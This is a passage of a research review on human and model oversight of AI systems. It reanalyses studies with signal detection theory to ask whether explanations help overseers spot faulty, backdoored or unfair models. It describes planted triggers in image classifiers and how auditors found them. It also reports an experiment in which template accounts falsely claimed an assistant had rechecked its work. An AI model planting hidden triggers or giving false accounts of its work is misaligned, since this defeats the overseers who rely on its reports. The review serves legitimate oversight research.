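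The researchers instead trained a program to decide from one explanation whether the model behind it relies on a cue. The program's accuracy is called the explainer divergence score, and guessing would score 50%. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the program on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on those of the remaining 30 of each.

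The models classified simple computer-generated shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. On a dataset of flat shapes, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time using integrated-gradients heatmaps. Since half the models were faulty, this gives a d′ of at least 1.1 to 1.9 for a single heatmap. On a dataset of three-dimensional scenes, it was right at least 98.7% of the time, a d′ above 4. It did almost as well on these scenes with images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the cue's class. Cardozo and colleagues think these heatmaps show nothing a person could use to recognize the fault.

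The program roughly approximates an ideal observer, but it differs from a person in three ways. It learned from labeled explanations of 140 models, while participants in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment had no such training. It can combine tiny differences across thousands of pixels, most of which a person would see as noise. And because the researchers trained a separate program for each cue, its training included many models with exactly the fault it had to find, while an overseer may not know the cue.

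The program may also have detected something other than reliance on the cue. Its near-perfect accuracy on unrelated images could come from any consistent difference between the two groups of models, including side effects of training on altered pictures. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a cue changes how a model processes unrelated classes. An overseer could use such a difference, but only after learning it from a collection of models known to be faulty.

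The two papers therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues found that people didn't reject faulty models when nobody told them about the cue. Cardozo and colleagues found that a trained program could identify such models from their explanations, but they didn't test whether people could. Researchers could have people judge the same heatmaps to calculate what share of the information people use, and to test whether practice with labeled examples increases it.

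### Finding planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, asked people to name a fault instead of rating a model. They used a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and contains 12 planted faults, each linking a trigger to a wrong label. For example, a fork can make the network label a photograph "cicada". Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji or a strawberry, four were everyday objects, and four were visual styles that affect the whole picture, such as elephant skin or wood grain.

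Nine tools produced feature visualizations for the wrong labels. For each trigger, participants saw ten images from one tool and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each tool had its own group of 100 participants, and another 100 saw the images from all nine tools together.

No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and the best result in the benchmark was 49%. People who saw images from all nine tools did best overall, but their lead was not statistically significant. Different tools worked for different triggers, and it was hard to predict which would work for which.

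A score of 49% with eight options corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, which would give about 82% in a two-way choice. But the 49% is an average over triggers of very different difficulty. None of the tools was successful with the four style triggers. If people were only guessing on those, they must have averaged about 67% on the other eight, a d′ of about 1.8. An overseer with these tools would then have a good chance of finding a fault tied to a patch or an object, but almost no chance of finding one tied to a style.

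The list of options makes the task easier than an audit, where the auditor has no list. A participant who sees yellow curves in the images can look for the matching option. Casper and colleagues also point out that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so naturally occurring faults may be harder to find. On the other hand, the participants were members of the public, and specialists might interpret the images better.

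Images generated for the wrong label's output unit helped people more than images generated for the ten internal units that most strongly drove that output. Those internal units often responded to features that had little to do with the trigger.

Casper and colleagues also tried 16 attribution methods on photographs that already contained a patch trigger, and compared each map with the patch's true location. Most methods did little better, if at all, than a simple program that marks the edges in a picture. The test involved no people, but an overseer would have had trouble finding the patch from maps that barely marked it.

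A competition that ended in March 2024 invited researchers to beat the 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the four featured entries, by Yun's team, set a new record. The paper gives that entry's score only in a chart, so this report doesn't include an exact d′ for it. Across the benchmark and the competition, several tools helped people find the patch and object triggers, but the style triggers remained hard to find.

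The competition also had a harder challenge, in which entrants had to name the network's four secret object triggers without a list of options. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organizers' results page, two of the five entries named all four, two named three, and one named only one. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

These results show that explanations can help people find an unknown fault under favorable conditions. The entrants were specialists who had six months and could test ideas on the network. They also knew that each fault existed and that its trigger was an everyday object. Auditors usually don't know this when they start. An organization could, however, plant similar faults to check whether its auditors find them.

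Both of the entries that named all four triggers used a clean network for comparison. Nicolson's method ranks words by how much more sensitive the suspect network is to each concept than a clean network is. Yun's team compared the two networks' predictions when choosing which images to show. Two entries are too few to prove that the comparison explains their success, but it is a plausible reason, because a network learns thousands of legitimate features and setting aside those that a clean network shares leaves far fewer to inspect. An overseer can do this only with a comparable network that does not have the same fault.

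All of these networks classify images, and the results may not hold for language models, which Casper and colleagues name as a next step for such tests. A style trigger in an image affects the whole picture and is hard to draw on its own. An overseer of a language model would instead look for words, topics or situations, which are easier to name but far more numerous.

### Noticing that a model is unfair

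A model that uses a person's sex to decide on a loan also relies on the wrong thing. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice this. It had 818 participants, most of them not experts in machine learning. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend loans. In a test set, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

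Each participant saw explanations of the model's decisions in seven scenarios. One scenario showed a man and a woman who were otherwise identical but received different decisions. For each scenario, participants answered four yes-or-no questions about whether the model was fair and used the right features. A participant's score was the number of answers that indicated bias, from 0 to 28.

In the first part of the study, 438 people judged the unfair model with one of six common displays. Average scores were lowest (10.5) for a set of graphs that show how the output would change with each feature, and highest (15.0) for a single bar divided into the features' contributions. Even with the best display, people gave an answer indicating bias only about half the time. The score also counts disagreement with the statement that the model uses all the features it should. A participant could disagree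 because the model ignores savings, for example, without being concerned about sex bias.

A follow-up experiment compared the unfair model with a fairer one, using the same style of display for both. The fairer model had to approve similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger people. Its accuracy was 79.0%, versus 81.4% for the unfair model. People who saw the fairer model perceived less bias (Cohen's d = −0.33).

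Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages in units of the spread within the groups, so it resembles d′. An effect of 0.33 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the unfair model will have a higher bias score than a randomly chosen person who saw the fairer model about 59% of the time. This effect probably understates how well one person could tell the models apart. Each participant saw only one model, so the spread includes differences in how readily people call any model biased.

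In another experiment, Kaufman and colleagues kept the unfair model and changed only the display. One version showed extra graphs when participants pointed at a feature, and the other left out the axes for simplicity. Participants who used the version with extra graphs perceived less bias (d = −0.27) and trusted the model more, but the two groups understood the model's decisions almost equally well. Changing the display affected perceived bias nearly as much as replacing the unfair model with a fairer one.

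When the researchers added the exact size and direction of each feature's effect to the graphs from the first part, understanding improved considerably (d = 0.68) and perceived bias rose slightly (d = 0.22). Everyone in this comparison judged the unfair model, so the added details may have helped people detect bias or just made them more likely to call any model biased. Testing the fairer model with and without the added details would help distinguish these explanations.

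Participants' views of the decisions were much more strongly associated with perceived bias. Participants who expected the model to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them one, perceived far less bias than the others (d = −0.98), although the model was equally unfair in every case. The researchers did not assign these views at random, so noticing the bias may have made people less willing to accept the decisions. But if agreeing with the decisions makes people less likely to notice bias, overseers whom a model treats well may judge its fairness poorly.

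## Why do people miss or misread differences that are on the screen?

An overseer may approve a faulty model because the heatmap barely showed the fault, because their attention was elsewhere, or because they saw the fault and drew the wrong conclusion.

### Masks, contours and heatmaps

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* tested how drawing style affects people's judgments of attribution maps. Of the 90 participants, 30 saw heatmaps, 30 saw contour lines and 30 saw binary masks. Each person judged 60 Grad-CAM maps. For each map, they saw a photograph with the object outlined and nine versions of the map. The versions differed in the cutoff between important and unimportant pixels for masks, the lowest score that got a line for contours, and the scores at which the color scale began and ended for heatmaps. Participants selected every version they thought captured the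 object faithfully, or none.

The researchers deliberately chose maps that fit the object imperfectly. They measured fit by overlap, which is the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area they cover together. People accepted more versions as overlap increased. An increase of 0.1 added about 0.85 accepted versions for maps drawn as contours, 0.80 for heatmaps and only 0.44 for masks. The researchers suggest that people discount the dim parts of a heatmap, whereas a mask gives every region above the cutoff the same weight.

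People accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map covered too much, but only 2.4 when it covered too little. This matters for finding spurious cues, because a classifier that uses both the horse and a fence behind it produces a map that covers more than the horse. People accepted this kind of misfit most often, even though they had been told in the instructions that the color should stay largely on the object.

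People also accepted fewer versions of maps with high entropy, a measure of how varied a map's scores are, especially when the map covered too much. A high-entropy map has many intermediate shades, while a low-entropy map looks almost two-toned. The researchers had expected the effect of entropy to depend on the drawing style, but found no significant sign that it did. A sound model with a messy map could therefore look worse than a faulty model with a tidy one, and switching from heatmaps to contours may not help.

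With masks and contours, people preferred higher cutoffs for maps that covered too much and lower cutoffs for maps that covered too little. But if a designer adjusts the cutoff for each model until its map looks right, an overseer comparing two models can miss the difference between them. A high cutoff can remove a faintly colored fence from one map while a low cutoff fills in the horse on the other, so that both models look sound. A single model drawn with two cutoffs can also look like two different models. Using one setting for both models, or a slider that changes both maps together, avoids these problems.

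### When each map has its own color scale

Identical settings don't help if the software has already rescaled each map separately, which is still common practice. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, takes the absolute value of every score and rescales each map to between 0 and 1 before evaluating it. That makes sense for comparing where different methods place importance, because their scores come in different units. But it removes the information an overseer needs to tell how strongly a model relies on something.

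Suppose an attribution method hides one region at a time and records how many percentage points the probability of "horse" falls. The table shows the results for three classifiers, and how strongly the fence is colored, from 0 (no color) to 1 (deepest red).

| Classifier | Fall without the fence | Fall without the horse | Fence color, map's own scale | Fence color, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
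| A | 60 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

When the software divides each map by its own maximum, A and B produce identical pictures, although A relies on the fence ten times as much as B does. Even an ideal observer could not tell the two models apart from these pictures. The fence also looks twice as important to B as to C, but C relies on it more than three times as much as B does. Dividing every score by 60, the largest in the set, shows the models' reliance on the fence in the correct order.

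Sundararajan and Taly (2018) gradually replaced the trained values in a digit-reading network with random ones. They made explanation maps with integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a blank one. This total approached zero as the network lost its ability to recognize the digit. But each map still used the full range of brightness, so the maps did not show the decline.

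Taking absolute values also hides changes in sign. As the network was randomized, parts of an "8" that had counted in favor of the label began to count against it, and absolute values give both the same color. When the signs were kept, the maps from the trained and randomized networks were uncorrelated. Sundararajan and Taly did not test whether people notice the difference in maps that show the signs.

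Rescaling can also make a cue appear where there is none. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) compared ways of scaling maps that show where a network responds to a concept, using 200 images that contained a tag and 200 that did not. Scaling each map separately made the maps for images without the tag substantially brighter on average, because even a very weak response gets the brightest color if it is the strongest in its map. An overseer could easily mistake such a map for evidence of a fault.

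In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) recommend using one color scale for a whole set of maps. In their pictures of damaged barley grains, the deepest color marks the 99th percentile of all scores in the set, so that a few extreme pixels don't make everything else look pale. A shared scale works across models only if their scores are in the same units, which is true of falls in probability but not necessarily of raw gradients. It would also leave B's map almost blank, hiding which regions B relies on most. Showing each map on both the shared scale and its own scale, with the size of the largest effect printed beside it, would let readers compare the models and still see which regions each one relies on most.

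### What people read from highlighted words

People may misread the colors even when the colors are accurate. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 Mechanical Turk workers 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words highlighted in shades of red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so any effect of a word's length or meaning on the ratings had to come from the reader.

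Shade had by far the strongest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length, probably because a longer word has a larger colored area, but fell beyond about eight letters. The same shade seemed less important in a longer sentence or when other words in the sentence were darker. Ratings also drifted upward during the experiment.

People gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, which suggests that they confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would be important. An overseer who reasons this way will tend to dismiss the kind of meaningless feature that a faulty model may rely on.

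Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and highlights from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three experiments, while each of the other irrelevant features affected them in only one or two. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found the effect of word length again with sentences from Wikipedia.

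They also found that the color of one word changes how important the next word seems. In their experiment with random shades, a darker "New" made "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A darker neighbor from outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With real attribution scores, neighbors still had an effect, but in a different pattern.

In their last experiment, Schuff and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the distortion. The first replaced the colors with bars of equal width, drawn separately from the text, which removed the effect of word length. The second used an algorithm to lighten words people were likely to overrate and darken those they were likely to underrate. This removed the drift over time but produced a new distortion related to word length. Most of the other effects remained with both methods.

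Some of these distortions should matter less when an overseer compares two models on the same text, because a given word has the same length in both displays. But the models may rely on different words. If one relies on a two-letter header and the other on "Christianity", the first could seem to rely on its word less, even if the two scores are equal. The neighboring words may also have different colors in the two displays. If ratings drift upward, the model the overseer examines second will seem to rely more heavily on its words.

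### Noticing a change and misjudging it

A display can also mislead the people who look at it most carefully. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to distinguish two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, Peekies also tended to be bluer and to have more cube-shaped blocks, while background color and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

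In the main experiment, 192 people (after exclusions) judged whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the classifier. One group saw counterfactual images, which changed each animal step by step. Another group saw a simple grid of images sorted by the classifier's output. A third group saw images with regions highlighted to show concepts the classifier had learned.

The counterfactual images were flawed because their background color changed slightly, although the background had no consistent effect on the classifier. Of the 62 people in this group, 29 said they saw no change and correctly called the background irrelevant. Another 21 noticed the change, and 12 of them wrongly concluded that the background mattered. The other nine thought the change was too small to be relevant. Missing the change led to the right answer only because the change meant nothing. If a change that subtle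 had revealed a real fault, nearly half the group would have missed it.

Counterfactual images helped people find the animal's color, which 82% correctly called relevant, compared with 59% in the group with the grid. Treating "relevant" as a "yes" and pooling the answers for all five attributes gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 and a bias (c) of −0.33 for the counterfactual images, against 1.8 and 0.07 for the grid. The lower c means that people who saw the counterfactual images were more inclined to call attributes relevant, which may explain part of the improvement on color.

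Many people who missed the role of color had seen the colors. They expected a relevant attribute to separate the two animals completely, so when they found both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies, they ruled color out. But the classifier used color as one clue among several. Spurious cues often work like this. For example, an overseer who expected every horse picture to carry the source tag would wrongly dismiss the tag after seeing horse pictures without it.

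People who saw the highlighted concepts were right 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some pointed out that when the whole animal is highlighted, the reason could be its color, shape or posture. Attribution maps have the same limitation because they show which pixels are important, but not which property of those pixels matters.

### Comparing the model's map with one's own

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a mathematical account of how people draw conclusions from attribution maps. In this account, people start by expecting the model to decide as they would. They then compare its map with the one they would have drawn for each label, and shift their guess toward the label whose map is the closer match.

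The theory describes this shift with Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

Here x is the image, e is the model's map and c is a label. The prior, P(c | x), is the probability a person gives, before seeing the map, to the model choosing c. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), measures how well the map fits that label. The sum covers all the labels being considered, so that the final probabilities add up to 1.

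The likelihood depends on the similarity s between the model's map and the map that the person would have drawn for c:

p(e | c, x) = λ · exp[−λ(1 − s)]

A larger λ means that the likelihood falls faster as the maps diverge. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's law of generalization, according to which people's tendency to treat two things alike declines roughly exponentially as the things become less similar. The similarity itself is:

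s = Σ eᵢhᵢ / (√Σeᵢ² · √Σhᵢ²)

In this formula, eᵢ is the score of pixel i in the model's map, and hᵢ is its score in the person's map. Two maps with the same pattern have a similarity of 1, and two that don't overlap have a similarity of 0.

Suppose a photograph shows a horse pulling a cart, and a person thinks the model has an 80% chance of answering "horse" and a 20% chance of answering "cart". Most of the color on the model's map is on the cart. The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the one the person would draw for "horse" and 0.8 to the one they would draw for "cart". With a λ of 5, this difference multiplies the odds of "cart" by exp[5 × (0.8 − 0.3)], or about 12. The odds rise from 1:4 to about 3:1, so the person now gives "cart" a probability of 75%.

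To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, of which a standard image classifier had labeled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given. The researchers estimated the prior from the answers of 41 people who saw no maps, and another 46 people saw the maps. Two further groups, of 65 and 72 people, marked the regions they considered important for each label, and the average of their drawings served as the person's map.

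Without maps, people expected the classifier to be right 73% of the time. The table shows how often their predictions matched the classifier's answers.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier was wrong | 33% | 47% |
| Classifier was right | 86% | 83% |

If predicting an error counts as a "yes", these rates give a d′ of about 0.64 without maps and 0.88 with them. But even with maps, people missed more than half of the classifier's errors.

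The theory's predictions for individual images correlated at 0.86 with people's success in predicting the classifier's answers. That figure overstates how much the comparison of maps explains, because the theory's prior came from people who saw the same images without maps. In a better test, on new images, the full theory predicted more accurately than the prior alone, though the improvement was modest (the mean squared error fell by 0.014). Replacing the similarity formula with a simple sum of pixel differences made the predictions slightly worse. The theory also accounted for cases in which explanations misled people, which happened on 33 of the 89 images.

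### Which differences the theory makes hard to see

Yang and colleagues tested predictions about labels, not comparisons between models. But suppose an overseer applies the same rule to two models and prefers the one whose map is closer to the map they expect. The table shows four cases for a picture with three regions of equal size: the object, a spurious cue and the rest. The numbers in parentheses are the scores for these regions, in that order.

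| Difference between the models | Expected map | First model | Second model | Similarity to expected map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second relies mainly on the cue | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.2, 0) | (0.2, 1, 0) | 0.98 and 0.20 |
| The second has the same pattern but is ten times weaker | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0.05, 0) | 0.89 and 0.89 |
| The first also uses the cue, the second also uses the rest | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.89 and 0.89 |
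| Only the second uses a cue that the overseer also finds relevant | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.89 and 1.00 |

Only the first difference should be easy to notice. The second disappears because the similarity formula ignores overall strength, just as separate color scales do. In the third case, the maps differ, but both are equally far from what the overseer expects. The last case is the most dangerous because the faulty model looks better. An overseer who thinks water helps make a picture a boat picture might prefer a classifier that relies on it. This is the belief bias that González and colleagues described.

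The theory also predicts that small cues are hard to notice. If the object covers 100 pixels and a source tag covers four, all with the same score, the map's similarity to the expected one is still 0.98, even if the classifier would fail without the tag. But the theory leaves out attention, and a bright spot in an otherwise empty corner might be easier to notice than it predicts.

The similarity rule also can't explain why participants in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* were much more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little. A map that covers the object and an equally large area around it has a similarity of 0.71 to the object's outline, and so does a map that covers only half the object. A more complete theory would have to penalize missing parts of the object more than extra regions.

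### More capable models are not necessarily easier to read

If people understand models by comparing them with themselves, greater capability should make a model easier to understand only if it also makes the model more like a person. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six image models. Two had learned from labeled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

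The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. For each feature, participants saw one synthetic image and nine real images that strongly activate it, along with heatmaps showing where it responds. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

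In the table, a location score of 50 means a click landed on a spot with average activity. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Training | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labeled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labeled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
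| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The four foundation models were better at classifying photographs, but all scored lower on location and agreement than ViT-B, a model of about the same size. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between capability and interpretability, and conclude that the two are largely unrelated. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant. The correlation between classification accuracy and location score was −0.48, so the study can't rule out that more capable models tend to be harder to understand.

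The size of the gap also depends on which heatmaps the researchers used to score the clicks. When they rescored the same clicks with a different attribution method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4.

Location scores were higher for models whose features respond to small, well-defined areas (a correlation of 0.91) and for models that group objects into broad categories as people do (0.84). The second result fits the idea that people understand a model by comparing it with themselves, but six models are too few to separate the two explanations.

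Colin and colleagues avoided the two-way forced choice common in earlier studies. In that task, people see images that activate a feature strongly or weakly, then pick which of two new images contains the feature. In a control experiment, they replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. People should then have scored about 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating ones. An earlier study had found ResNet-50 easier to interpret, with a score of 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from the control baselines, the gains in the sensitivity measure d′ are 0.99 for ResNet-50 and 1.06 for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 no longer leads.

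People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a model. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest scores for location and agreement. An overseer who chose between DINOv2 and ViT-B based on their own confidence would narrowly prefer DINOv2.

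## Do explanations sharpen error detection or only change how readily overseers object?

Many overseers never compare two models. A radiologist or factory inspector works with one system and decides whether to accept each output. In signal detection terms, rejecting a wrong output is a hit and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm. An explanation could help overseers tell wrong outputs from correct ones (a higher d′) or only change how readily they reject outputs (a shifted criterion).

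Someone who can spot wrong outputs can also count them, and so find the worse of two models. If a model's error rate is e, the overseer rejects this share of its outputs:

share rejected = F + e(H − F)

Suppose an overseer rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones. The overseer will then reject 22% of outputs from a model that errs 5% of the time and 26% from a model that errs 15% of the time. A 10-point difference in error rates becomes a 4-point difference in rejection rates, which would take about 1,800 outputs from each model to detect reliably.

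Still, neither ability guarantees the other. A classifier that relies on a source tag makes no extra errors while the tag is present, so checking its outputs does not reveal the reliance. People can also correct individual errors without realizing that the system has failed. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to 0%. For the last ten recordings, every recommendation was wrong, and participants overruled 58% of them. Yet only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. Requiring half the participants to judge each recording before seeing the recommendation did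 not help. The system gave no explanations, so the experiment does not show whether explanations would have made the decline easier to notice.

### Why unfair outputs are a harder signal

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight reduces risk only if overseers reliably detect errors, meaning inaccurate or unfair outputs. They propose studying error detection with signal detection theory, because features of the task, the system and the person can affect either sensitivity or response bias (the criterion).

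The theory applies easily to inaccuracy, because a patient either has a tumor or doesn't, and a later test can usually show which. With unfairness, Langer and colleagues point out, someone must first choose a standard, and that choice determines which outputs count as errors. The loan model described earlier refused a woman and approved an otherwise identical man. Her refusal was unfair if fairness means treating like cases alike. If it means approving similar shares of men and women, only the overall pattern of decisions can be unfair, not a single refusal.

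The choice of fairness standard can change the measured d′ even when the overseer's answers stay the same. Suppose an overseer objects to 40 of 100 decisions. By one standard, 50 of the decisions are unfair and the overseer objected to 30 of them, which gives a d′ of 1.09. By another standard, a different 50 are unfair and the overseer objected to 20 of them, which gives a d′ of zero. Researchers studying unfairness detection therefore have to state their standard and tell the overseers what it is.

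Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that monitoring fairness between groups requires data from many decisions. An explanation of one decision might show that the model used the applicant's sex, but it cannot show each group's approval rate. There is also an older debate about whether people who report more discrimination are better at recognizing it or just more willing to report it. Jakob (2026), in *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, describes much of what researchers have said about this as speculation.

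### Recommendations lower the threshold

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) measured d′ and c for people with different kinds of AI assistance. In each word puzzle, the 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present among 16 words, some of them misleading. The advice came from pre-generated GPT-4 answers, 70% of which were correct. Participants solved ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

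A "yes" here means accepting a theme, so c does not measure how readily people objected to the AI. The table compares each kind of assistance to no AI.

| Assistance | Change in c |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

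People needed less evidence when they had a recommendation, and least when it came with an explanation. The explanation increased the recommendation's effect by 0.15, about two and a half times the standard error. The kind of assistance had no significant effect on sensitivity (d′).

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. The formulas for d′ and c imply that random error should be about twice as large in d′ as in c. The standard error for c was 0.06, so the standard error for d′ was probably about 0.12. The study could easily have missed a 0.2 increase in d′ from an explanation.

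The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, may not have done any harm. People were very reluctant to accept a theme at baseline (c = 1.16). For someone with a d′ of 1, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 raises the share of real themes they accept from 25% to 37%, and the share of false ones from 5% to 9%. If half the themes are real, that person becomes more accurate. The shift is a problem where a false positive does much more harm than a miss, as in Benk and Miller's example of a forensic analyst identifying suspects.

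Participants who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d′, but their c did not differ. Benk and Miller conclude from this that expertise does not protect against the shift. A more direct test would check whether the shift was smaller in knowledgeable people. Participants were members of the public solving puzzles, so the result may not apply to professionals who use an AI system in their own field.

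### Language models that check other models

Organizations increasingly have one language model check another's work, and the model under review often describes the steps it took. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Accuracy* whether such descriptions make the overseeing model too trusting. Five models each judged 19 tasks. In each task, a user wanted a restaurant that met several requirements, such as low prices and good service, and an assistant recommended one. The recommended restaurant either met all the requirements or failed exactly one. The overseer saw the candidate restaurants and excerpts from customer reviews, then accepted or rejected the recommendation.

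The researchers varied the account that came with the recommendation and whether each review named the restaurant it described. They wrote the accounts from templates, so the accounts did not reflect any real checking. The table combines the five overseers' judgments when the reviews did not name the restaurant, out of 4,551 judgments in total.

| Account | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
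|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed, one step per requirement | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim to have rechecked the key requirement | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers rejected nearly every wrong recommendation, even when the account falsely claimed that the assistant had rechecked the requirement that the recommendation broke. But as the accounts became more detailed, the overseers also rejected more correct recommendations. In the most susceptible model, Qwen3-Next-80B, false rejections rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the longest one. Two other open-weight models showed smaller increases. False rejections changed little for Claude Opus 4.6 (from 22% to 30%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (from 26% to 37%), and neither trend was significant.

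Chen and colleagues conclude that the explanations changed how readily overseers objected (the criterion) but not how well they told wrong recommendations from right ones (sensitivity, measured by d′). The d′ values can't fully support this because the hit rates are so close to 100%. When overseers reject every wrong recommendation, z(H), the z-score of the hit rate, depends on the correction used for extreme rates, and its true value could be much higher. If the true hit rate was 99.99% throughout, d′ fell from about 4.0 to 3.5 as false rejections rose from 39% to 60%. Using errors that are harder to spot would lower the hit rate and make a change in sensitivity visible.

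When the reviews did not name the restaurants, about 60% of the reasons for false rejections were that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names removed this reason and reduced Qwen's false rejection rate with the longest account from 96% to 65%. Even with names, the rate rose with the detail of the account, starting at 25% with no account. In many of the remaining cases, overseers treated a requirement that no review confirmed as unmet. Qwen's confidence did not help identify false rejections, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 for them and 94.9 for correct acceptances.

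The overseer could always see the review that exposed the error. The experiment therefore did not test concealed errors, where an overseer might have only the explanation to go on and a convincing one could do more damage.

Newer models can also have extreme criteria. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which tested detection without explanations, reports that people correctly identified about 85% of both real and generated portraits. Claude Opus 4.8 identified 96.2% of the generated ones but only 31.8% of the real ones. Its d′ was 1.30 and its c was −1.12, compared with 2.09 and 0.02 for people. Claude Fable 5 caught every generated portrait but called 22.7% of the real ones generated, while GPT-5.6 Sol leaned toward calling portraits real.

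### Heatmaps in real inspection work

The best evidence that explanations can improve error detection comes from people doing tasks from their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 Siemens factory workers inspect 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. They also had 113 radiologists look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Everyone saw an AI system's score for each image, and a randomly chosen half of each group also saw a heatmap of the regions behind that score.

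Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on the two kinds of picture, from 88.6% to 96.3% for workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% for radiologists. Neither group took longer. Senoner and colleagues also report how often people overruled the AI, so d′ and c can be estimated from the group averages.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
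|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Correct predictions overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| d′ | 2.61 | 4.06 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| c | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Heatmaps greatly increased the factory workers' sensitivity and barely changed their criterion. The radiologists' sensitivity rose only slightly, and they mostly became more willing to accept the AI's predictions, right or wrong. The figures for wrong predictions are uncertain, though, because the AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. One unusual image could therefore change the result considerably.

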